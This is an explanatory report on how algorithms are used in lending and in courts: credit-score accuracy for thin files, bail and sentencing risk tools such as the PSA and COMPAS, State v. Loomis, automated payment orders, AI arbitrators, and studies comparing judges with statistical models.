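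A more accurate model could reduce lending to one group and increase it to another. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%. Its old model gives everyone in one group an 8% chance, so the lender approves them all. A better model splits the group into halves with chances of 4% and 12%. The lender now refuses the 12% half, although 88% of those people would have repaid. In a second group, the old model gives everyone a 12% chance, so the lender refuses them all. The new model splits that group into halves with chances of 6% and 18%, and the 6% half can now borrow.

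The lender earns more from both groups, but approvals fall in one and rise in the other. Which groups gain depends on where each group stood relative to the cut-off and how much the new model can learn about its members, not on average accuracy.

### Thin credit files

Models can learn much less about some people than others. Blattner and Nelson tested a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, on people who had applied for mortgages. Their data came from TransUnion, an American credit bureau, and covered 50 million consumers between 2009 and 2017. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers counted anyone as a defaulter who fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within 24 months of applying.

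The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. Within these groups, the score more often ranked a safe borrower below a risky one. Noise of this kind also affects calibration. Blattner and Nelson found that people from different groups with the same score had different default rates. Their simulations produced the same pattern when the scores were noisy but not biased for or against anyone.

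One possible cause of the gap in accuracy was the model itself. US law bars lenders from using race to predict default, so a single model might fit the majority well and everyone else badly, especially if minority borrowers made up only a small part of the data used to build it. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts about each one. They tried a separate model for each group, and they reweighted the data so that each group counted equally. Neither change had much effect on the gap.

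Differences in the contents of credit files explained much more, accounting for 46% to 53% of the gaps in accuracy. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with thin files (one or two accounts ever held), but 0.85 for people who had held 10 to 14 accounts. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have thin files. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, and the AUC was 0.72 for people with such a default, against 0.82 for people with clean files.

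The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with clean files, for whom the score has to predict a first default. Blattner and Nelson found some evidence that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict from any file. They also suspected that some borrowers had defaulted on payday loans, which don't normally appear in the main bureaus' files, but adding those loans to their models did not narrow the gap.

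Their estimates rest on several approximations. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and used the bureau's estimates of people's incomes. They counted people as rejected if a mortgage lender checked their credit files and no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters, which would include some people who changed their minds. The data end in 2017, so newer scores may perform differently.

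Someone with a thin credit file who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one, so the file is still thin when the next lender checks it. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". A wrongful refusal can therefore keep an applicant from getting later loans too.

### Why rereading a thin file may not help

When a lender knows little about an applicant, its best estimate lies close to the average for similar people. Blattner and Nelson's model of lending expresses this as a weighted average. With a single source of information it is

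estimate = (h × file + h₀ × average) / (h + h₀)

All three quantities are log-odds, as in scorecards, but here they are the log-odds of default. "File" is what the applicant's own record suggests, and "average" is the figure for her group. The weight h is the precision of the file, which is higher when the record is more reliable. The weight h₀ is higher when the group's members are more alike.

Suppose two applicants' files both indicate log-odds of default of −3, or a 4.7% chance. Their group's average is −2, or 11.9%, and h₀ is 1. The lender's limit is still 10%.

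| Information about the applicant | Total precision | Estimated log-odds | Chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick file | 3 | −2.75 | 6.0% | Approve |
| Thin file | 0.2 | −2.17 | 10.3% | Refuse |
| Thin file and bank statements | 1.2 | −2.55 | 7.3% | Approve |

The lender refuses the applicant with the short credit history because it contains too little information to move her estimated risk away from the average, even though she has done nothing worse than the applicant with the longer history.

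An underwriter who rereads the thin file has the same few facts as the software, so her best estimate is also 10.3%. She may feel more certain, but the extra confidence must come from something outside the file, such as a hunch or a stereotype. Howell and colleagues' results are a reason to worry about which applicants would benefit from that confidence.

A reviewer can help by getting new information. The last row assumes that the applicant's bank statements also suggest log-odds of −3, with a precision of 1, which is enough to bring the applicant under the limit. A reviewer might also ask about a new job or savings held elsewhere. But the information has to predict default, and the payday-loan records show that adding data doesn't always make scores equally accurate. Software can also read bank statements, so this mainly supports getting better evidence, and employing a person only where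 that is the best way to get it.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that the random error in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority mortgage applicants as for others. This makes minority applicants' scores about a fifth as precise, where precision is the inverse of the error's variance. In simulations with their model, giving both groups equally precise scores reduced the disparity in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants reversed inefficient refusals, in which the loan would have been worth making.

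### Mistakes in the credit file

A long credit file can contain errors. Suppose a bureau attaches a stranger's missed payment to the file of the applicant who scored 581 on the earlier scorecard. The model works as designed, but the false record takes 35 points off her score. That puts her just below the 550 she needs for automatic approval, so her application goes to an underwriter.

The harm done by an error depends on the applicant's correct score. Suppose a missed payment that belongs to someone else lowers an applicant's score by 35 points. An applicant who should have scored 600 falls to 565 and still gets the loan, though perhaps at a higher rate. One who should have scored 530 falls to 495, below the cut-off of 500, and the software refuses him. With the correct score, his application would have gone to an underwriter, who might have asked about the missed payment and learned that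 it was not his. Instead, he has to find the error himself, and he may not know to look for one.

Blattner and Nelson cite a 2013 report by the US Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer protection agency, on how common measurement errors in credit data are. They also note that some lenders do not report defaults to the main credit bureaus. Other research they cite found that forbearance, which lets borrowers pause or reduce payments, was more common among low-income borrowers and in areas with more minority residents, so credit files may understate some borrowers' difficulties. Credit scores become less accurate when a missing default makes a risky borrower look safe or a false one makes a safe borrower look risky.

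A lender may not discover these errors by testing its model, because it usually tests the model against the same kind of records. If a bureau wrongly reports a default, the test counts the borrower as a defaulter and scores the model's correct prediction that she would repay as a mistake.

### When conditions change

A model trained on past loans can also go wrong when the economy changes. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), an amended quarterly report to US regulators, compares the returns the company expected when it arranged its personal loans with the returns it now forecasts. It expects loans from the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2024, and from the last quarter of 2024, to miss their targets.

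Loans from the other seven quarters up to March 2026 are on course to meet their targets. Someone who had invested equally in all twelve quarters could expect about 10.8% a year after servicing fees, in line with the overall target. Missing a target does not mean investors lost money, and the target also depends on how many borrowers repay early. These are the company's own forecasts and may change as borrowers repay or default.

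Upstart acknowledges that its models do not predict economic conditions. It publishes an index of how those conditions affect repayment of its unsecured personal loans. At the end of June 2026 the index was about 1.50, against a baseline of 1.0, which means the economy was adding roughly 50% to the risk on those loans.

A rise of that size can make a lender's cut-off too lenient without changing the order in which the model ranks applicants. If every borrower's chance of default goes up by half, an applicant at 7% moves to 10.5%, which is above a 10% limit. A lender that checks only the AUC, which measures only ranking, will miss the problem. Comparing predicted with actual defaults can reveal it, but only after borrowers fall behind.

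In *When Models Fail*, Khoei uses the COVID-19 shock to test automated car-loan underwriting and finds that its use varies widely both between lenders and within them. Some lenders process a large share of applications with automated systems, while others still depend mainly on people. A human underwriter can react to news of mass layoffs before the resulting defaults appear in the model's data, but she may also overreact, because an unprecedented shock is new to her too.

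When a lender approves too many risky borrowers, whoever holds the loans takes the immediate loss. Institutional investors bought 61% of the loans made through Upstart in the first half of 2026, measured by dollar value, while banks and credit unions took 31% and Upstart kept 8%. The split may have been different for the loans that are now falling short. The company credits its better recent results partly to "increased conservatism in underwriting", along with a steadier economy and improved models. Greater conservatism usually means refusing more people or charging them more, so some of the burden of earlier mistakes falls on later applicants, including those who would have repaid.

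## What do courts and arbitrators leave to algorithms?

Courts leave much less to software than lenders do. American judges consult risk scores when deciding bail and sentences, and some parole boards use them, but a person still makes the ruling. Some judges and their staff also use language models to summarise documents or draft text. Software produces the order only in narrow procedures, mainly for debts nobody disputes, and in private arbitration where both sides have agreed to it.

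### From nine facts to a bail recommendation

The PSA, the nine-factor bail tool, predicts whether someone released before trial will miss a hearing, whether the police will arrest him again, and whether they will arrest him for a violent offence. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which runs the tool.

Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a laptop worth $1,500. He is already awaiting trial on another charge, has one conviction for a misdemeanor (a less serious crime), and missed a court date last year. He has no felony or violent convictions and has never received a jail sentence.

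| Fact about the defendant | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Another charge pending when arrested | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| All other factors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No violence flag** |

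The totals for missed hearings and new arrests convert to scales from 1 to 6, with 6 the riskiest. The violence total produces only a flag, which appears once the total reaches four points. If the police had arrested this man for punching someone, the violent offence would have added two points and triggered the flag.

The pending charge adds three of the seven points behind his new-arrest score. If prosecutors had dropped that charge but the court's records still listed it, his correct total would be four points and his new-arrest score would be 3 instead of 5. His missed-hearing score would stay at 4, because three and four points convert to the same score.

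Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand and requires courts to use an automated system to avoid human error. The report to the judge must show the result for each of the nine factors and keep the three scores separate. A defence lawyer who knows the published points can therefore check the sum and find a mistake like the dropped charge.

The PSA's weights come from logistic regression, the method behind many credit scorecards. Stanford Law School (2019) explains in a fact sheet that the developers based them on odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 for a pending charge, for example, would mean that the charge doubles the odds of a new arrest when the other facts are the same. The regression multiplies these ratios, whereas the PSA adds points, which is simpler but loses some precision. The PSA also leaves out housing, employment, mental health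 and drug use.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each jurisdiction has to write its own release conditions matrix before it starts using the tool. This table matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision, since the scores themselves do not specify what a judge should do with the defendant.

The matrix used by Tuolumne County, California (2024) puts the laptop defendant at the third of four release levels, with reminders of his court dates, a monthly criminal record check and a monthly automated check-in. The *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, from Boone County Adult Court Services, puts him at the highest of three levels, with a weekly check-in. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), he would have one phone call and one in-person meeting with an officer every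 two weeks.

Counties can also attach very different probabilities to the same score. A score of 5 for new arrests means a 55% chance of staying arrest-free in Tuolumne County's matrix and a 74% chance in Boone County's. Tuolumne County borrowed its percentages from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, and plans to replace them when it has local data. Until then, a judge there could greatly overestimate or underestimate a defendant's chance of being arrested again.

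Officials decide what consequences to attach to a score, and jurisdictions differ most over detention. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* leaves detention out because the matrix is meant to apply only after a judge has decided to release someone. New Jersey's framework includes it. If the laptop defendant had once served a jail sentence, he would get two more points, raising his total to nine and his score for a new arrest to 6. Tuolumne County would then move him up to its fourth release level, with monthly check-ins in person. In New Jersey, the formula would give him the same score, but a 6 on either scale leads to "No Release Recommended" if the law allows detention for the charge, as it generally does for indictable offences, the state's more serious crimes.

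Some recommendations don't depend on the score. New Jersey Courts recommends against release for anyone charged with murder or any of several firearms offences, even if the defendant has the lowest possible scores. In New Orleans, the violence flag raises the defendant's risk level by one, according to the City of New Orleans, and the highest level leads to a detention hearing. Tuolumne County lets its pretrial staff raise a defendant's release level by one if the alleged offence is serious or violent, but its matrix has no matching rule that lets them lower it.

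Judges in all these places can depart from the recommendation, but the people who wrote the matrix have already decided what level of risk calls for weekly meetings.

### What is known about COMPAS

Outsiders can't check a COMPAS score in the same way. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that the American company Northpointe, now Equivant, designed to help prison and probation agencies choose supervision and treatment. Some judges also see its scores at sentencing.

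The company has published the general form of the calculation but not the weights. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe how COMPAS collects 137 pieces of information and combines many of them into subscales, such as history of violence. The formula for the risk of violent reoffending then has five inputs:

risk = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(education and work problems) + w₅(history of noncompliance)

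Each w is a secret weight. Noncompliance includes breaking the terms of probation. The documentation lists the questions used for each subscale, but not how much each answer counts. Some questions concern the person's circumstances more than his crimes, such as how hard it is for him to find a job above the minimum wage compared with others.

Rudin and colleagues tested the published description against scores from Broward County, Florida. If the formula simply multiplied age by a fixed weight, each extra year would lower the score by the same amount. The researchers looked at the lowest score at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal record, and found that the yearly decrease was not constant. They estimated that each year lowered the raw score for general reoffending by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, but by only 0.021 after 50.

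The researchers did not have people's answers about work, education or drug use, so they had to assume that some people at each age had given the least risky answers. Only the company can confirm that assumption, which limits their reconstruction but also supports their main complaint that outsiders cannot settle even a basic question about how the formula treats age.

They also found people with long criminal records and low scores. The low scores could come from typing errors or mistakes in the court data, or they could be correct results of the formula. With the PSA, a lawyer could find out which by adding up the points.

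A COMPAS score is also easy to misread as the probability that someone will reoffend. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that the scores from 1 to 10 are deciles, which rank a person against a comparison group of other offenders. Someone who scores 4 looks riskier than 30% of the group and less risky than 60%. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low, 5 to 7 as moderate and 8 to 10 as high. A score of 10 puts someone in the riskiest tenth of the group, whatever share of that tenth goes on to reoffend.

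Each agency chooses its comparison group, and the choice can change a person's score. If a man's raw score is higher than those of 35% of a mixed national group but only 15% of prisoners, he scores 4 against the first group and 2 against the second.

The PSA is a weighted sum, and COMPAS appears to be one too, although it has a reputation as artificial intelligence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal justice agency using advanced machine learning to assess risk, the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. Its system used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They suggest that machine learning adds little when a tool uses only a few facts, such as age and past convictions, because it helps most with complicated data such as text or images. None of this shows whether any of these formulas predict better than a judge, or equally well for every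 racial group.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the others, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

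A report prepared for the sentencing judge included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk assessment, and Loomis's history, including his record under supervision. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five years of supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

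Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He said that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, and that the score judged him by what other people had done and took his sex into account.

The state's supreme court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, the justices pointed out that Loomis could see the scores and check the facts behind them, including 21 listed questions and answers about his criminal history. Such a check would let a defendant spot a recorded arrest that never happened, but not a formula that gave a correct fact far too much weight.

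On the second argument, the court agreed that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not particular high-risk individuals. It would therefore raise a constitutional problem if a judge let the score decide the sentence, but a judge could consider it alongside other information. The justices noted that Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expects its staff to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases, and said they expected judges to use similar discretion.

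Loomis believed COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. No one could settle the dispute because the formula was secret. The court allowed COMPAS to use sex either way, because men reoffend more often on average and a tool that ignored this would misjudge both sexes. The court did not decide whether this use violated the separate constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because Loomis had not argued that it did.

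The ruling set limits on how Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Within those limits, they may use the scores to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to consider whether supervision would be safe, and to set its conditions.

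Any sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score must also warn the judge about five things:

- The company has kept the formula secret.
- The scores describe groups, not individuals.
- Some studies have raised concerns that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- It compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

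The court allowed the warnings to change as new evidence appeared. A Wisconsin validation study, for example, could make the fourth one unnecessary.

These limits are weaker than they look. If a judge may use a low score to keep someone out of prison, scores already help decide who goes there. The requirement for independent reasons is also easy to meet, since the crime and the defendant's record nearly always provide some. In Loomis's case, the judge cited the risk assessment when he refused probation. He later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the supreme court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The judge may well have been right, but nobody can test his memory of how much the score influenced him.

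The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling remained binding only in Wisconsin.

### Drafts and summaries

A language model can influence a ruling without scoring anyone. A judge might ask one to summarise 400 pages of evidence or turn her notes into a draft. She still decides the case, but a summary that leaves out an important letter can change her decision.

Official guidance for judges in England and Wales says AI can be useful for summarising text, but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. In the United States, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings in 2025. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern in one judge's chambers and a law clerk in the other's had used AI tools to prepare them. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

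### The robot judges of Estonia and China

Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge to replace human judges, either for small claims or for court cases in general. It was looking at ways to automate procedural steps, including parts of the payment order procedure, which handles simple demands for money. News outlets had reported in 2019 that Estonia was building a robot judge to decide small claims of up to €7,000, and the story spread widely and is still cited as an example of automated justice.

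China's courts use a great deal of AI, though mostly for tasks that support the judge's decision. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest, issued an opinion setting out the permitted uses. They include helping to file cases, finding similar past cases, drafting documents and warning when a proposed judgment departs from the usual pattern. The opinion forbids AI to decide cases in place of a judge. Judges may use AI results only for reference and remain responsible for the judgment.

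Some of the more dramatic reports are about much simpler systems. The "virtual judge" that the Beijing Internet Court introduced in 2019 was an animated figure that answered litigants' questions about procedure. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court went further in 2024, when it began using a language model that helps judges at several stages of a case, including drafting the judgment.

The official rule establishes who is responsible, but it does not show how carefully judges read the drafts. The warnings about unusual judgments could also influence judges' decisions, because a judge who has to explain every departure from the pattern, but not decisions that follow it, has a reason to follow it even when a case is unusual.

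### Payment orders

Germany has used ordinary data processing for decades to automate a type of court order called a payment order. The procedure, known as the *Mahnverfahren*, lets a creditor claim money without first proving the debt. The Code of Civil Procedure expressly allows courts to process these cases by machine, and central courts handle them in bulk.

Suppose a furniture shop says a customer owes it €800. The shop enters the parties' names, the amount and the reason for the debt on a standard form. The court's software checks that the application is complete and meets the formal requirements, and court staff deal with applications that have problems. If everything is in order, the court sends the customer a payment order, which states that the court has not examined whether the shop is entitled to the money.

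The customer then has two weeks to pay or object. She can object by returning a form, without giving reasons. If she does, the order cannot be enforced, and either side can ask to move the case to an ordinary court, where the shop has to prove its claim before a judge.

If the customer does nothing, the shop can apply for an enforcement order, which has the same force as a judgment against someone who failed to appear in court. As soon as she is served with it, the shop can send a bailiff to collect the debt. She has another two weeks to object. An objection again sends the case to an ordinary court but does not by itself stop the collection.

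This is full automation with review on request, at least in routine cases. The software does not predict anything about the customer or try to work out who is right. The procedure assumes from her silence that she does not dispute the debt. That is often a fair assumption, but some people stay silent because they are ill, have moved house or are afraid to open letters from a court. They can end up paying a debt they never owed, without any person or machine having checked the claim.

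### AI arbitrators

Arbitration allows more automation because the parties choose to arbitrate. A private arbitrator settles their dispute instead of a court, and the arbitrator's decision, called an award, is normally binding. US courts can set an award aside only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding her powers. An ordinary factual mistake is usually not enough.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. A typical case might involve a builder who says a developer still owes him for extra work. These cases have no hearing, so the system does not have to judge how witnesses behave.

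The parties first submit their claims and evidence. The software identifies the issues and summarises each side's position, which the parties can check and correct. The software then compares the evidence with the claims, recommends a result and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs the final award.

Letting the parties correct the summary is a useful safeguard because the builder knows his own case best and is well placed to notice if the software has missed an invoice. He cannot correct the later reasoning in the same way, so he depends on the arbitrator to notice if the software misreads the contract. The arbitrator is still involved, but how much of the decision she makes depends on whether she goes back to the documents or reads only the draft.

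Arbitrus, a service from an American start-up, goes further and offers awards that its software decides and writes. Two companies can agree in their contract to send future disputes to it. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner needs a court to enforce the award. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 does not define an arbitrator, so the loser could argue that the law assumes a human one. The winner could reply that both companies chose the software and should keep to their agreement.

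California's Senate Bill 574 would bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The state Senate passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. The bill would clearly prohibit an arbitrator from letting a language model choose the winner. It is harder to apply to the AAA's system. The arbitrator there can reject the software's draft, which suggests that she still makes the decision, but the software has already weighed the evidence and proposed a winner.

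## Do risk scores predict better than judges?

Risk scores predict who will reoffend better than chance, but not by a wide margin. In simulations, a good statistical model made fewer mistakes than New York's bail judges, partly because it treated similar cases alike. But no court was using that model, and the simpler tools that courts do use have a weaker record.

### Accuracy of the tools in use

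Researchers usually test a risk tool by comparing people's scores with what they later did. Desmarais and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six American pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

The range is wider for tools used at sentencing. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 36 studies from seven countries. They relied mainly on the 16 that had more than 500 participants and did not involve a tool's developers. These 16 studies reported AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. Six of them tested the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, one of the world's most widely used tools, and reported AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69. Smaller studies and those with a developer among the authors typically reported better results.

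Even the 16 stronger studies had problems. In ten of them, all American, the researchers could usually see records from only one state, so someone who moved away and committed a crime elsewhere would appear not to have reoffended. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 as having a high risk of bias, although they acknowledged that their checklist came from medicine and might be too strict for research on crime.

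Only two of the 36 studies checked calibration, both for Static-99, a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were, so a judge who took its percentages literally would have overestimated these men's average risk of reoffending.

### What the accuracy means for one defendant

AUC measures only how well a tool ranks defendants, so an AUC of 0.70 does not mean that the tool is right about 70% of them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people will reoffend, and a court labels the 300 with the highest scores as high-risk. If the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.70 means that about 146 of the 300 labeled high-risk will reoffend and 154 will not. The score still gives the judge useful information, because someone with the label has a 49% chance of reoffending, compared with 22% for someone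 without it.

Violent crime is harder to predict because it is rarer. Some critics argue that too few defendants commit violent crimes before trial for any tool to predict them reliably. Desmarais and colleagues reply that pretrial tools predict these crimes much better than chance. Both are partly right. If 30 of 1,000 defendants will commit a violent crime and the tool again has an AUC of 0.70, the 100 defendants with the highest scores will include about eight or nine of the 30, compared with about three in a random 100. But a judge who jailed all 100 would jail more than 90 people who would not have committed a violent crime.

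### Rearrest is a poor measure of crime

Most of these studies count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending. Those records miss the many crimes that victims don't report and others that the police don't solve, and they include some arrests of innocent people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the gap between crimes committed and crimes recorded varies with the resources of the local police.

Suppose 40 of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime. The police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood, which they patrol heavily, and a quarter in the second, so the rearrest rates are 20% and 10%. A tool that predicts rearrest perfectly will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. The tool will still look accurate in a validation study that uses rearrests to measure reoffending.

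Missed court dates are a better test because courts record who fails to appear, and those records don't depend on where police patrol. But missing a court date is much less serious than committing a crime, so a study's choice of outcome matters.

### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a gradient-boosted machine learning model with judges in New York City, using cases from 2008 to 2013. The model predicted who would miss court if released, based only on facts the judges also had at the bail hearing, such as the current charge and criminal record.

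Bail suits this comparison because the judge's task is close to pure prediction. In New York's non-felony cases, the risk of failing to appear was the only legal basis for bail decisions, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study. A sentencing judge, by contrast, may imprison someone as punishment, even if that person is unlikely to offend again.

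To deal with the selective labels problem, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80, and 15 of them miss court. Since both see the same mix of cases, the strict judge has prevented three missed hearings by jailing ten more people. The researchers then have the model pick ten people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. They can check its choices because they know what all 90 did. If six of the ten missed court, jailing them would have prevented six missed hearings, compared with the strict judge's three.

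The method does not cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers repeated their calculations under different assumptions about how strongly information missing from the records had influenced those decisions.

In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, using the model's choices could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A city could not have both gains in full. "Crime" in these figures mostly means failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% does not measure the drop in robberies and assaults. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while narrowing racial disparities.

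### Where the judges went wrong

The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. For example, a man arrested for shoplifting may be high-risk because he has missed five court dates.

Strict judges jailed more defendants than lenient judges did, and the additional defendants came from across the whole range of predicted risk, including some of the safest, rather than only from the next-riskiest. If a city asked its judges to be tougher, many of the additional people they jailed would therefore be people who would have come back to court.

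The researchers also built a model to predict what the judges would decide, rather than what the defendants would do. Following that model would have reduced crime more than following the judges, probably because it learned how judges usually weigh the facts and left out what varied from one hearing to the next, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's mood. In these cases, what judges saw in the courtroom seems to have misled them more often than it helped, though some of it must be useful.

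Other research shows judges deciding less carefully or consistently than they believe. In a 2001 experiment on bail, a simple rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Studies of asylum cases have found extreme differences between the decisions of judges who were assigned cases at random, and some judges seem less likely to grant a request just after granting several others. A formula with poor weights can be just as wrong, but it gives identical defendants the same score.

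### Testing judges one at a time

A judge may release a high-risk defendant because she thinks jail is too harsh for a 19-year-old, or because she knows something reassuring that is not in the file, so the release alone does not show that she predicted badly. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test that allows for both possibilities and used it to estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes.

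A judge fails the test if no consistent level of strictness could explain her decisions. Suppose half of the high-risk defendants she releases miss court, while similar cases handled by more lenient judges suggest that at most 30% of the low-risk defendants she jails would have done so. If she accepts a 50% risk, she had no reason to jail the low-risk group, and if she doesn't, she should not have released the high-risk group. Private information about the defendants can't explain this pattern, because if she had used it well, the people she released would have been less likely to miss court, on average, than the people she jailed.

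The test compares only defendants towards whom the judge might reasonably be equally lenient, such as those of the same race and age group. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) covers the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, a total of 243,118 cases. After a correction for running many tests, five of the 25 failed. When the researchers grouped defendants by race and by whether the charge was a felony, eight failed. "At least 20% of judges" therefore means at least five busy judges in one city. The judges who passed may still have predicted badly, because passing shows only that some combination of preferences and private information could explain their decisions.

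The judges who failed the test reacted too little to differences in risk. Their clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth, and none of the 25 judges failed the test on defendants in the middle. This partly supports a court version of the referral band that lenders use, in which a judge relies on the score at the extremes and on her own judgement in between. It also suggests that a score could help most in cases that look easy on paper.

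The result depends on an assumption about what judges care about. A defendant with young children, for example, might be more likely to miss a hearing because she can't find childcare, and the judge might also be more reluctant to jail her. The data do not record family circumstances, so the test could count the judge's sympathy as a bad prediction. Rambachan and Ludwig reached similar conclusions under several such assumptions, but they could not rule out this kind of error.

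They also simulated replacing the judges who made systematic mistakes with a statistical rule. The rule did at least as well as those judges under a range of assumptions about how harmful missed hearings are compared with needless detention. When the rule replaced every judge, the results were more mixed and depended on how much weight the city gave each kind of error.

### Why a simulation is not a deployment

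These simulations assume that a court does exactly what the model recommends. Judges often override risk scores, and a randomised trial of the PSA found that showing it to judges did not significantly change their error rates. The New York simulations also treat the decision as a choice between jail and release. In practice, a judge often sets bail, and whether the defendant goes home depends partly on his savings.

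A model may also work less well after the law changes. New York changed its bail rules in 2019, so judges there now decide bail under different conditions from those in the data. Defendants' behavior may change too. If a city starts sending text reminders, for example, some people with a record of missed hearings will start turning up, and the model will overestimate their risk until someone retrains it.

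The New York model is also more sophisticated than the tools that most courts use. A study by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) suggests that the PSA can do worse than a judge in choosing between releasing a defendant on his signature and setting cash bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA's recommendations, followed alone, had a higher overall error rate than the judges' own decisions and would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. The New York results therefore show what a good model might achieve, but they are weak evidence for buying any particular tool.

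### Lay people against COMPAS

Some of the best-known evidence against risk scores comes from Dressel and Farid (2018), *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, which found that online volunteers with no legal training were about as accurate and fair as the COMPAS risk score. The volunteers read short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Individual volunteers were right about 62% of the time on average, COMPAS about 65%, and a majority vote of 20 volunteers 67%.

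Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137 inputs. Because the simple formula is free, this is a strong argument against paying for a secret one, but not against using formulas in general.

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, argued that the experiment favoured the algorithm. They reasoned that the algorithm was more accurate than the individual volunteers and about as accurate as a group of 20, and that defendants appear before a single judge rather than a group.

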